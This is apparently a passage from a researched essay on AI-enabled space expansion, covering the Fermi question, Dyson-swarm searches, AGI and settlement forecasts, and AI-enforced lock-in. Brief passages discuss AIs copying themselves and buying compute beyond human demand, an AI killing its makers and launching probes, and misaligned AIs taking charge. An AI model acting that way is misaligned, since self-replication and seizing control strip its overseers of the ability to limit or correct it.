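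Over longer periods, the rules on reproduction would matter more, because restraint by most minds would achieve little if a few kept copying themselves. If one mind in a million doubled its numbers every week and the rest never reproduced, its copies would be as numerous as all the others after about 20 weeks. Several of Caviola and Saad's respondents expected this kind of runaway growth if digital minds were free to copy themselves. Governments could ban copying, limit its rate or require every copy to be monitored, but Hanson has doubts about enforcing such limits.

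Requiring a mind's consent before copying it would not be enough to prevent exploitation. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* quotes a warning that, if employers wanted compliant workers, an unusually compliant mind could copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass". Hanson's argument about wages explains why this could happen without coercion.

Every copy also needs a computer, so whoever owns the computers can limit the population without passing any law. If people own all of them, there will be as many digital minds as people are willing to pay for. Arbel and colleagues propose companies that humans would own but AIs would run, with the power to buy computing for their own purposes. These AIs could earn money and spend it on more copies, so the population could keep growing after human customers had all the help they wanted. The human owners could still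 stop this if they noticed and were willing to give up the profits.

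## If expansion is possible, why do we see no one else doing it?

The Milky Way has about 250 billion stars. If only one in a billion had produced an intelligent species, there would have been about 250 such species, and many would have had a long head start on us. Armstrong and Sandberg cite an estimate that three quarters of the galaxy's stars that could host complex life are older than the Sun. Self-replicating probes might need only millions of years to fill the galaxy, yet nobody has found an alien probe, ruin or signal. Why we have found none is known as the Fermi question, after the physicist Enrico Fermi.

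The possibility of travel between galaxies makes the question harder, because visitors could have come from more places. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how far probes can travel, then ran the calculation backwards in time to count the galaxies from which a probe could have reached us by now.

| Launched | At 50% of light speed | At 80% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years ago | 263,000 galaxies | 1.0 million | 1.9 million |
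| 2 billion years ago | 2.6 million | 9.6 million | 16.7 million |
| 5 billion years ago | 77 million | 245 million | 388 million |

We therefore can't explain the absence of visitors just by saying that our galaxy happens to have no one else in it. These counts depend on probes still working after flights of up to billions of years. If no probe can survive a flight between galaxies, we only have to explain why nobody has come from within the Milky Way.

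### Is the hard part behind us or ahead?

In 1961 the astronomer Frank Drake wrote a list of factors to organise a conference on the search for alien signals. The Drake equation multiplies them to give the number of civilisations now transmitting to us. The first three, as listed in *The Drake Equation at 60* (Gertz, 2021), are the rate at which Sun-like stars form, the share of stars with planets and the number of Earth-like planets around each. The next three are the shares of those planets that develop life, intelligence and an interest in contacting us, and the last is how long a civilisation keeps transmitting. Astronomers now know that nearly all stars have planets, and the galaxy may have around 300 million rocky ones where water could be liquid. The shares for life and intelligence are still guesses, and Gertz concludes that the equation can't give us the answer.

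Robin Hanson coined the name "Great Filter" in the 1990s for whatever makes it so rare for lifeless matter to become a civilisation that spreads between the stars. It could be one very improbable step or several. The important question for us is whether we have already passed it.

Suppose each of the 2.6 million galaxies has 300 million suitable planets, or about 800 trillion in all. If one planet in a billion had reached our stage in time, there would have been about 800,000 civilisations, and none of them came here. Our own chance of spreading would then probably be less than one in 200,000. But if only one planet in 10¹⁵ gets as far as we have, there may never have been another civilisation to come here, and we can't infer much about our own prospects.

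This is why Nick Bostrom wrote in 2008 that he hoped the search for extraterrestrial life would find nothing. If microbes had arisen independently on Mars, life would probably start easily, and more of the filter would have to lie at later steps, including those we haven't taken yet.

Armstrong and Sandberg doubt that every civilisation destroys itself before launching its first probes, because the time between inventing dangerous technology and launching probes might be only a few decades. Some researchers have proposed that AI is what destroys them. But an AI that killed its makers could send out probes itself, as in one ending of *AI 2027*, so this explains why we see no one else only if such AIs also die out or don't expand.

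### Perhaps there is nobody else

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the puzzle comes largely from treating uncertain estimates as known values. People put a single best guess into each factor of the Drake equation and get a large number of civilisations. When Sandberg and his colleagues instead use ranges that reflect how little anyone knows, they find a substantial chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

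As an example with invented odds, suppose the Milky Way has 300 million suitable planets, and we think these five values for the chance that a planet produces a civilisation are equally likely.

| Chance per planet | Expected civilisations in the galaxy | Chance that there are none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 300 | Almost 0% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.3 | 74% |
| 1 in 10¹² | 0.0003 | Over 99.9% |
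| 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.0000003 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.0000000003 | Almost 100% |
| Average | 60 | 75% |

The average is 60 civilisations. If that were a known rate, the chance of an empty galaxy would be about one in 10²⁶. Yet the assumptions that produce this average also give a 75 per cent chance that the galaxy is empty, because nearly all of the 60 come from the first row.

Including other galaxies weakens this answer but doesn't rule it out. The chance that there is nobody else falls from 75 to about 29 per cent when all 2.6 million galaxies are counted.

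The argument depends on how low the range goes. Someone who is confident that life starts on at least one suitable planet in a thousand, and that intelligence often follows, won't find a large chance that we are alone. But that confidence needs support, and we have only one example of life, which we were certain to find because we are part of it. I think Sandberg and colleagues' answer is the strongest of the three discussed here, both for this reason and because it doesn't require aliens to have any particular motives.

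### Perhaps they are far away

Robin Hanson and three co-authors think expanding civilisations do exist. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), they call aliens "loud", or "grabby", if they expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they occupy. Their simple model of these aliens starts from the date humans appeared.

Suppose a planet has to complete six very improbable steps to produce a civilisation. The chance that it has completed all six rises with the sixth power of the time available, so a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Small red stars can shine for trillions of years. If their planets are habitable, most civilisations should appear far in the future, and we are oddly early in a universe only 13.8 billion years old.

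Hanson and his co-authors answer that there is a deadline. Loud aliens will fill the universe early, and after that no new civilisation can arise in empty space. Anyone who finds the sky empty must therefore have come before they arrived. The model has three parameters, and the authors think they can estimate each to within about a factor of four:

- **How steeply the rate of new civilisations rises over time.** This comes from the number of hard steps in the history of life on Earth.
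- **How common loud civilisations are overall.** The authors work this out by treating our date as a typical one for such a civilisation to appear.
- **How fast they expand.** Slow expansion would leave huge altered regions in our sky, and we see none, so it is probably fast.

We would have little time to see a fast-expanding civilisation before it reached us, because its frontier would follow closely behind its light. If a civilisation started a billion light years away and spread towards us at half the speed of light, we would see it for a billion years before it arrived, ignoring cosmic expansion. At 99 per cent of light speed, we would see it for only about ten million years. There could therefore be many loud civilisations whose light hasn't reached us, and on this model we might not meet one for hundreds of millions of years.

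If this is right, an empty sky is not evidence that expansion is impossible. But our descendants would have to share the reachable universe, so the largest population estimates in the previous section would be too high.

The weak point is the claim that we are early. Red dwarfs, the small stars that live longest, give off flares that might strip a planet of its atmosphere, and Gertz says we don't know whether life can survive around them. If it can't, we may not be early, and there is much less need for a deadline. The model also assumes that expansion is easy to see.

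### Perhaps they spread quietly

Sergey Ivliev, an independent researcher, disputes that last assumption in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026). Ivliev thinks the decisive threshold is industry beyond the home planet that AI can run, repair and extend with little biological help. After that, a civilisation could use few resources to send machines to other stars as observatories, archives and stores of genomes. The machines would use little power and copy themselves only under strict limits, so they would give off no waste heat detectable from Earth.

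A ten-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of light speed would have 4.5 × 10¹³ joules of kinetic energy, about as much energy as sunlight delivers to a square kilometre near Earth in nine hours. Even at that speed, it could cross the galaxy in ten million years.

According to Ivliev, the astrophysicist Sergey Popov reached a different conclusion in May 2026. Popov expects complex civilisations to hand more of their big decisions to AI. If the main motives for spreading through the galaxy are prestige and romance, a rational AI would have no reason to do it.

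Ivliev agrees about prestige but says that what is rational depends on one's goals. An AI that wanted to preserve life or knowledge would want backups in case of a disaster at home. He writes the condition for sending them as pV > c, where p is the chance of a disaster, V is the value of what would be lost and c is the cost of the probes. This leaves out the chance that a backup works. If only one archive in a million would ever restore anything, the expected benefit is a million times smaller, though the probes cost so little that they might still be worth sending.

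A bigger problem with Popov's explanation is that it must hold for every civilisation and every group within each one. Armstrong and Sandberg list several reasons why someone would expand anyway. Some groups would want to settle space, and others would want to escape their rulers. The rulers might send out police probes to stop them, or claim distant galaxies before a rival could. Explanations in which all advanced civilisations turn inward, or sleep until the universe is colder, have the same problem.

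But the objection that it takes only one civilisation to expand also applies to Ivliev's idea that civilisations stay quiet. A single civilisation that wanted more power could build something we could see. Armstrong and Sandberg describe a possible exception, in which the first civilisation to spread leaves probes everywhere to stop anyone else from building, so its decision alone could keep the whole region quiet.

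Ivliev concludes that there probably were no old, probe-building civilisations near us, because even quiet probes should have reached us. Sandberg and colleagues give a similar answer, but Ivliev thinks the rare step may be developing a stable, self-extending industry, which we have yet to do. He gives no strong reason to think the rare step is this one rather than the origin of life.

Quiet visitors might have left traces in the solar system. Ellery suggests looking on the Moon for unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium, which nuclear reactors could have left behind. Traces of asteroid mining would be much harder to distinguish from the effects of natural processes.

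### The search for waste heat

Searches with two infrared satellites, IRAS and ISO, found no sign of the waste heat that Dyson predicted. *Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) reported seven candidates among about five million stars. All were red dwarfs within about 1,000 light years, and each seemed to give off more infrared light than expected, as it would if a swarm were capturing roughly 7 to 17 per cent of its output.

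In the third *Project Hephaistos* paper, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) found that the stars were ordinary. Young stars often have warm dust around them, but these showed no convincing signs of youth. The James Webb Space Telescope then looked at two of the seven. In the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) report that the extra infrared light came from distant galaxies almost directly behind the stars. The earlier telescope's images were too blurred to separate the galaxies from the stars. A real swarm would have been too close to its star for even Webb to separate the two.

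The other five have no confirmed explanation yet, but they are unlikely to hold up as candidates. For most of the seven, the infrared light is slightly off-centre from the star, and several have radio emission nearby, which red dwarfs rarely produce. Among five million stars, a few chance alignments with other objects aren't surprising.

Astronomers have also looked for whole galaxies full of swarms. Such a galaxy would be unusually faint in visible light and unusually bright in infrared. *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) acknowledges that ordinary dust has a similar effect. A 2015 survey of about 100,000 objects could rule out only swarms that caught more than about half of a galaxy's starlight.

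Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) did better by modelling the stars, dust and central black hole of each galaxy together in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*. Tests with artificial swarms added to the data showed that the method could detect swarms catching as little as 4 to 5 per cent of the starlight in galaxies with little star formation. It found no swarms in 129 real galaxies. They conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 2.6 per cent of galaxies have swarms catching a quarter of their starlight.

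That is a good result, but it still allows up to one galaxy in 40 to be full of swarms, which is a lot. If only one in a million were, a sample of 129 would almost certainly include none of them. A single swarm in a distant galaxy would also be too faint to pick out among billions of ordinary stars.

The searches could also be using the wrong wavelengths. Landauer's limit is lower for colder computers, and *Slysh haloes* (2026) argues that a civilisation trying to make its energy last would release its heat at very low temperatures. A swarm at 30 kelvins would radiate mostly at wavelengths around 100 microns, much longer than those Curtis and colleagues used. But it would need 10,000 times the radiator area of a swarm at 300 kelvins to release the same power, so builders short of material would prefer a warmer design.

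### How much should an empty sky worry us?

The absence of any visible sign of other civilisations is strong evidence against the idea that civilisations are common and usually expand. It is weaker evidence against our own expansion, because there may have been no earlier civilisations to expand.

The invented odds above give a rough idea of how much weaker. If no civilisation ever expands, we are certain to see nobody. If every civilisation expands and can cross between galaxies, those odds give a 29 per cent chance that nobody was there to reach us. Someone who started out thinking these two cases equally likely should now give the second a probability of about 23 per cent. If probes can't cross between galaxies, that rises to about 43 per cent. Someone who is sure that life starts easily should choose a much lower probability, while someone who thinks we are a freak event should hardly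 change their estimate.

Even this may overstate how much we can infer from seeing no one else. If another civilisation had taken over the solar system a billion years ago, humans would probably never have evolved, so anyone who asks why they see no one else is likely to live in an empty neighbourhood. Philosophers disagree about how much to discount the evidence for this reason.

A confirmed Dyson swarm would be stronger evidence than any of these arguments that the engineering works, though it would also mean that another civilisation had built one before us.

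## How well can anyone forecast this, and what do forecasters say?

The plans for dismantling Mercury and launching probes are exploratory engineering, meaning they describe what known physics allows, not when it might happen. This method has had some striking successes, but people who predicted dates for space settlement have mostly been wrong.

### What a calculation can settle

In 1903 Tsiolkovsky worked out how fast a rocket could go:

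v = u × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here v is the speed gained, u is the exhaust speed, and m₀ and m₁ are the rocket's masses with and without its fuel. Escaping Earth's gravity takes 11.2 kilometres per second, ignoring losses on the way up. Hydrogen burned with oxygen leaves a rocket at about 4.5 kilometres per second, so the rocket must weigh 12 times as much full as empty, which is difficult but possible. If gunpowder gives 1 kilometre per second, the ratio is more than 70,000. Tsiolkovsky could therefore identify promising fuels 41 years before any rocket reached space, though he couldn't have used the equation to predict that the first to do so would be a German missile.

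In 1945, about 19 years before the first such satellite was launched, the writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed that three satellites, each fixed above a point on the equator, could relay radio and television around the world. He was right about the orbit, but his proposal included living quarters for a crew, and the real satellites were uncrewed.

The physicist Gerard O'Neill made similar calculations for huge rotating space colonies, and in 1974 he estimated that one for 10,000 people could be ready as early as 1988. Nobody has started building one. His designs may well be structurally sound, but launches stayed expensive and nobody was willing to pay for a colony.

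A sound design is good evidence that something can be built if the design's assumptions hold, but failing to find a design is weaker evidence that it can't be. For example, gunpowder is hopeless for reaching orbit, but multistage rockets with better solid fuels have since done it.

### How hard is a starship?

The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra thinks a vast population of superhuman AIs would probably take a year or two to develop "truly sci-fi technologies", such as spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light. In their essay *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Denain and Ho (2026) argue that people who make such claims have thought a lot about how capable AI might become but very little about how difficult the technologies are to develop.

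They find it plausible that AIs would improve very quickly once they did all AI research. But this would produce starships in two years only if a shortage of skilled workers is the main obstacle to building them. A nuclear weapon, they point out, is probably harder to develop than an axe, whoever is doing it. They propose three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely, such as a probe that copies itself from local materials in a new star system and launches the copies at a large fraction of light speed.
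2. State some assumptions about the AIs, including how many there are, how fast they work and what physical equipment they control.
3. Estimate how long those AIs would take, or what resources they would need.

Denain and Ho can think of only one public example, Binder's design for a solar power system built by robots. Armstrong and Sandberg worked out the physics for probes but simply assumed that machines could do all the work.

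The ten-gram laser sail described earlier is a rough example. It would need a laser about 100,000 times as powerful as today's best long-running ones. Starting from one of those, capacity would have to double about 17 times. At seven months per doubling, one of Binder's rates for current technology, that would take about ten years. Finishing in two years would require a doubling every six weeks.

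Starting from one laser is too pessimistic, since existing factories could make many at once, but leaving out the design work, the testing and a kilometre-wide array of telescopes is too optimistic. This sail would also reach only 8.5 per cent of light speed. Cotra's date is easier to believe if "develop" means finishing a design, because AIs could do much of the design work by thinking.

Denain and Ho start with AIs as good as human experts, in response to the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. If a billion of these AIs could build something in a few years, they argue, a billion smarter ones surely could too. Smarter AIs might also build things that the expert-level ones couldn't, so this approach can only show that a technology might come sooner than people expect. Denain and Ho also admit that they picked Tsiolkovsky and Clarke to illustrate their point,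 and that a full list of such attempts might look much worse.

### How often have futurists been right?

The programmer Dan Luu checked old predictions by people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that all of them had poor records. The inventor Ray Kurzweil claims to be right 86 per cent of the time. Luu scored the predictions cited for that claim and found that 7 per cent were right. He put the physicist Michio Kaku's rate at 3 per cent. Most of O'Neill's predictions are too far off to judge, but those whose dates have passed did very badly.

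Luu found that poor predictors tended to apply one big idea to everything and rarely examined their past mistakes. Kurzweil's big idea was that exponential growth would continue in almost every field. Estimates of a fast industrial explosion also depend on growth continuing, so anyone making them needs a reason to expect it at each stage. Binder tries to give such reasons for energy and materials.

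Volunteers judged about half of the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 for 2009 to be right, but more than half of those he made for 2019 to be strongly wrong, according to *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020). This is one man's record, but it suggests that forecasting twenty years ahead is much harder than forecasting ten, and 2050 is more than twenty years away.

*The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) is more encouraging. Karnofsky asked the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions that three science fiction writers made in their non-fiction, nearly all at least 30 years ahead. Isaac Asimov and Clarke got about half right, and Robert Heinlein about 35 per cent. Karnofsky thinks this is respectable for casual guesses and expects careful forecasts of AI to do better.

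The scores depend partly on the scorer. In 1949 Heinlein predicted that space travel would arrive in much less than fifty years, and Arb marked this wrong. One reader disagreed, and Yuri Gagarin did orbit Earth only 12 years after the prediction. But if Heinlein meant travel for ordinary passengers, he was too optimistic.

A forecaster's score also depends on how difficult the predictions are. Luu gives Bryan Caplan 100 per cent because he mostly bets against other people's bold claims. Betting against dates for space settlement would have worked well so far. Futurism's *When Will the First Human Space Colony Be Established?*, for example, reported Elon Musk's plan to send people to Mars by 2020. Such misses are a good reason to distrust early dates, but we can't tell from them whether settlement will eventually happen.

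### Long chains and vivid stories

Multiplying the six claims from the beginning, at 80 per cent each, gave a 26 per cent chance that all are true. That is correct only if they are independent. Otherwise, each probability has to assume that the earlier claims have already come true:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

Suppose there is a 75 per cent chance that AI becomes good at engineering, and that each claim is 95 per cent likely if it does and 35 per cent likely if it doesn't. Each claim is still 80 per cent likely overall, but the chance that all six are true is now 55 per cent, more than double the earlier answer.

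In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. He assumed a 50 per cent chance of clearing each, which gave Trump about a 2 per cent chance of winning the nomination. Trump cleared them all. That one result can't prove the estimate wrong, but the chances for the later hurdles should have been higher, because a candidate who has cleared several is probably stronger than he looked at the start.

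Multiplying the probabilities of each step also gives too low an answer when it counts only one way of completing a step. A probe could brake with a fusion rocket, an antimatter rocket or a magnetic sail. If each has an independent 40 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 78 per cent. But if all three also depend on the same electronics, which have a 50 per cent chance of surviving the journey, the overall chance falls to 39 per cent.

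A sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. If twenty steps are each given a 90 per cent chance, multiplying them gives about 12 per cent, but that figure is too low if several of the steps are the same problem described in different words.

Stories tend to cause the opposite mistake by making events seem too likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about the likelihood of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a suspension. Both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, but the second group's estimates were about three times as high because the invasion gave them a reason to imagine the suspension.

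*AI 2027* has the same effect on readers. If a story contains ten independent details, each 70 per cent likely, the chance that all of them come true is about 3 per cent. Scenarios are still useful because they can expose gaps in a plan. But an estimate of how likely space settlement is has to cover every route to it, including those that no scenario describes.

### When do forecasters expect AGI?

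The latest forecasts seem to disagree by more than twenty years, partly because they ask about different things.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April–May survey of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts and receive a score. The AI Futures Project published its newest forecast on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

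| Forecast | What has to exist | Median or main estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | A commercial AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour | 80% chance before 2100; if so, 2050 |
| The same, superforecasters | The same | 80% chance before 2100; if so, 2047 |
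| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system that passes a Turing test (convincing judges that it is human), a language test and a school maths exam, and learns an old video game | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system that passes harder tests, including a two-hour Turing test with images and audio | November 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | AI researchers so good that a company would choose them alone over the world's best human researchers without AI | Probably during 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |

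The institute's dates assume that a majority of its panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts' median estimate of the chance of that is 80 per cent. Their median date, if it happens, is 2050, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly half of 80 per cent, or 40 per cent. The same calculation gives 20 per cent by 2039 and 60 per cent by 2065. These figures are approximate because multiplying two medians doesn't always give the median of the experts' individual answers.

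The panel may be too cautious. Its members also forecast how long a software task AI could complete with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, but a model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

Lifland and colleagues moved their dates earlier because METR, an organisation that tests AI, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. METR gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made some errors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Quickly, There's No Time* that such an AI researcher is possible in 2027 but slightly less likely than not.

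Naam is more sceptical. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work at OpenAI and Google than benchmark-based forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. But he uses little data from Anthropic, because it has released less, and Anthropic's progress is what persuaded Lifland and colleagues, so both could be right about the companies they looked at.

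Forecasts also change quickly. The median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was April 2030 in February 2025, June 2033 that October, and November 2030 a year later. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* concludes that no group's forecasts are especially reliable, so they can't establish that AGI will arrive soon or rule it out. That seems right, and it would be unwise to rely on a plan that works only if AGI arrives on a particular date.

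### What do they expect in space?

There are far fewer forecasts of space settlement. The table gives the latest Metaculus figures found for each question, and some are more than a year old.

| Question | Median or probability | Forecasters | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many people will live on Mars in 2050? | 2 or 3 | 113 | Metaculus, March 2025 |
| Will humans have a sustainable off-world presence by 2100? | 40% | 626 | Metaculus, November 2025 |
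| When will someone complete the first O'Neill cylinder, or a variant? | 2097 | 35 | Metaculus, June 2025 |
| When will someone first fully emulate a human brain? | 2073 | 173 | Metaculus, October 2025 |
| Will mind uploading have happened five years after AGI? | 4.5% | 85 | Metaculus, October 2026 |
| Will a Dyson swarm be under construction five years after AGI? | 0.3% | 46 | Metaculus, November 2025 |
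| When will humanity use more than a millionth of the Sun's output? | About 2314 | 63 | Metaculus, December 2024 |

The forecast ranges are very wide. The middle half of the forecast for brain emulation runs from 2042 to 2207, and forecasters give a 21 per cent chance that the first O'Neill cylinder will come after 2199. The digital-minds survey's estimate of a 50 per cent chance by 2050 isn't comparable with either brain question, because it also counts AIs not copied from a brain.

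These forecasters mostly don't expect an industrial explosion soon after AGI. Their median forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI is 7.4 per cent a year, which would double the economy in about ten years. Humanity's 2012 power use would have to double about 24 times to reach a millionth of the Sun's output. That would take about 24 years if power use doubled every year, as in the faster industrial scenarios, but the forecast is almost three centuries.

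These forecasts are evidence against a quick expansion, but not strong evidence. Few people answered the questions, and nobody will learn for decades whether they got the longest-range ones right. Some estimates also changed considerably in about a year. The estimate for a sustainable off-world presence fell from 60 per cent to 40, and the estimate for uploading within five years of AGI rose from 1 per cent to 4.5. A probability of 0.3 per cent from 46 people is best read as "very unlikely", since they could hardly distinguish it from 0.1 or 1 per cent.

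In April 2025, a handful of traders on Manifold's play-money market *Before what year will human civilization build a Dyson Sphere?* gave much higher odds, about 16 per cent, that a structure capturing at least 1 per cent of the Sun's energy would exist by 2100. They put the chance of "never" at 51 per cent. With so few traders, a single enthusiast could move the price.

AI may eventually provide better forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. But in a test about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what would happen if something else happened first. Most questions about settlement after AGI are conditional.

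### Why an AGI date isn't a settlement date

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work, so an AI could meet it without being able to repair pumps or do the other physical work a factory on the Moon would need. A spacefaring civilisation would still require someone to build capable robots, automate whole supply chains, move them off Earth and keep funding the project.

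Some of this takes time however clever the designers are. Good launch opportunities to Mars come about every 26 months. If each experiment there depended on the results of the last and had to wait for the next launch, ten experiments would take more than 20 years. AIs could shorten this with simulations or by sending many experiments at once. But learning whether children grow up healthy in Martian gravity would still take most of a childhood, so machines could probably settle Mars earlier than families could.

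Suppose AGI arrives in either 2030 or 2050, and self-sufficient industry in space follows either 10 or 100 years later. That industry could then arrive in 2040, 2060, 2130 or 2150, a range of 110 years. Knowing exactly when AGI will arrive would reduce the range to 90 years. The 31 years Armstrong and Sandberg give for dismantling Mercury would start only once that industry was working there.

The delay could also be endless if governments banned self-expanding factories or if nobody wanted what the factories would build in space. And people could live on the Moon before AGI exists, with supplies sent by rocket from Earth.

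## Could a few early decisions fix the outcome for good?

Political arrangements rarely last as long as their founders hope. Hitler said his Reich would last a thousand years, and it lasted twelve. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could change this, because people could use it to build institutions that pursue the same goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They claim only that this would be feasible, and spend little time on whether anyone would do it.

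They say a feature of the future locks in at a certain moment if a very well-informed observer would see many possible outcomes before it and far fewer with a real chance after it. A locked-in world can still change a great deal. If either the United States or China came to dominate everyone else, the winner's laws might change every decade, but which country won could still matter a billion years later.

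### How an institution could stop changing

A government that wanted to enforce one constitution for ever would first have to record what the constitution means. With only a written text, later readers would argue about cases its drafters never imagined, but a stored mind could answer questions about those cases. That mind could be a brain emulation of a drafter, or an AI that had discussed thousands of awkward cases with the drafters. This assumes that AGI is possible and that it can learn someone's values well enough to apply them to situations the person never faced.

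The record then has to survive, which is easy with digital data. Suppose, pessimistically, that each stored bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping each year. The government keeps 21 copies, compares them every year and corrects any bit that disagrees with the majority. An error gets through only if at least 11 copies of the same bit flip in the same year, which has a chance of about 3.5 × 10⁻²⁸. A mind stored as 100 terabytes would then have about a 1 in 3,600 chance of picking up even one wrong bit in a billion years. The calculation assumes that copies fail independently, so they would have to be stored far apart, since one earthquake could destroy every copy in a building.

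Interpretation is harder. An AI that runs a country has to keep learning, and learning might change what it wants. Finnveden and colleagues admit that they can't rule this out, but they suggest several precautions:

- For each hard case, the institution starts up a fresh copy of the original judge.
- It briefs several copies in different ways and compares their verdicts.
- It often resets its working AIs to a state that it has tested thoroughly.
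- Copies that have learned little supervise copies that have learned a lot.

These precautions would work well against random drift, but less well against an argument that persuaded every copy. If a judge had last run a million years ago, whoever briefed it would also have a lot of influence over its verdict. An institution could refuse to hear dangerous arguments, or even halt philosophy and technology. But if it halted technology before it could leave Earth, the Sun would eventually destroy it.

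All of this also assumes that developers can align an AI, meaning make it reliably pursue the goals they intend. Nobody knows how to do that yet for very capable systems. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of this problem, because human-level AIs would be enough and a dominant government could take its time checking them. They expect misaligned AIs to end up in charge if developers never solve even the easier version, and that would be unlikely to keep the future open.

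Finally, the institution has to defend itself. Governments usually fall because foreigners invade, supporters desert or successors want something different. AI soldiers and officials would not desert or die, and a world government would face no foreign invaders. But the argument assumes that one institution already dominates the world, so we can't use it to judge how likely that is. Ageing may also matter less than it seems. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer, so immortality would achieve little without a loyal army.

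They are most confident that an institution could last for millions of years on Earth, since it could do so by stagnating completely. They put the chance that one could feasibly last a trillion years at 20 per cent or more. Karnofsky relied on lock-in when he argued that this could be the most important century in history. He later listed lock-in among the weakest parts of his case in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* and called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

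### From ten years in power to for ever

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), William MacAskill adds several ways the outcome could be fixed without a dictator. People who lived indefinitely could keep their influence for just as long. Parents and AI developers could choose the values of the minds they create, which might end the moral progress that comes from each generation disagreeing with the last. People could edit their own minds to make a belief unshakeable, perhaps to prove their loyalty to a religion or party. Once engineers had invented everything worth inventing, no new technology would upset the existing order.

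A dictator with the same tools might not even need secret police, because citizens designed to love the regime would never rebel.

MacAskill thinks rulers could reach what he calls "lock-in escape velocity" without ever needing a plan to hold power forever. A government could secure its position for ten years, use those years to secure the next 20, use those to secure the next 40, and so on.

Doubling the term each time isn't enough to make a regime permanent, though. A regime with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each term would have only a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten terms, or about 10,000 years, and would certainly fall eventually. If its risk of falling also halved each term, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, it would have about an 81 per cent chance of never falling. Because each term is twice as long as the last, the risk per year would have to drop by three quarters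 from one term to the next. An automated army might produce one or two such drops, but the regime would need them to continue until the risk was almost nothing.

MacAskill points out that people in power have always tried to entrench their beliefs. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. He also thinks entrenchment could begin well before AGI exists. For example, if the United States led the way to superintelligence and built AI institutions on its constitution, some decisions made in the eighteenth century would shape the far future. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance (a measure of spread) in how valuable the future could be.

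Finnveden and colleagues offer a more general reason to expect lock-in. If the world has some fixed chance of entering a permanent state each year, it will enter one eventually. At 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance over 5,000 years is more than 99 per cent. But the yearly chance need not be fixed, because people who had seen one attempt at lock-in fail might get better at preventing the next.

### Three contests, and the value of a head start

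Space matters here because nearly all the energy and material is there. One model divides the struggle for control into three contests, each of which takes place only if nobody won the one before. The first is for Earth, and the winner would probably have the best AI or the first self-copying machines. The second is for the Sun's energy, and the third is for the galaxy. The model's rough guess is that the contest for Earth has about a 70 per cent chance of being decisive and the contest for the Sun's energy about 30 per cent. The contest for the galaxy has almost no chance of being decisive, because several powers that each had part of a Dyson swarm could launch starships at nearly the same time.

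Controlling the Sun's energy would be a greater advantage than claiming the nearest star. A thousandth of a full swarm of solar collectors, at Armstrong and Sandberg's figure of one-third efficiency, would deliver about 7 billion times the power humanity used in 2012. Its owner could launch far more ships than a rival who had set off earlier without a swarm, and could block the laser beam pushing the rival's ship.

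Whoever starts first also has an advantage if the swarm builds itself. Suppose two powers begin with equal equipment, multiply it at the same rate, never fight, and stop when their collectors together surround the Sun. The table shows the leader's share under two of Binder's doubling times for current technology.

| Head start | Leader's share, doubling every 7 months | Leader's share, doubling every 17 months |
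|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 52% | 51% |
| 1 year | 77% | 62% |
| 4 years | 99% | 88% |

A power that started four years late could make up for it by starting with more equipment. To match a rival's initial $500 million, it would have to spend about $58 billion if growth were at the faster rate, but only $3.5 billion if it were at the slower one. The advantage of starting first therefore depends heavily on a growth rate that nobody has achieved.

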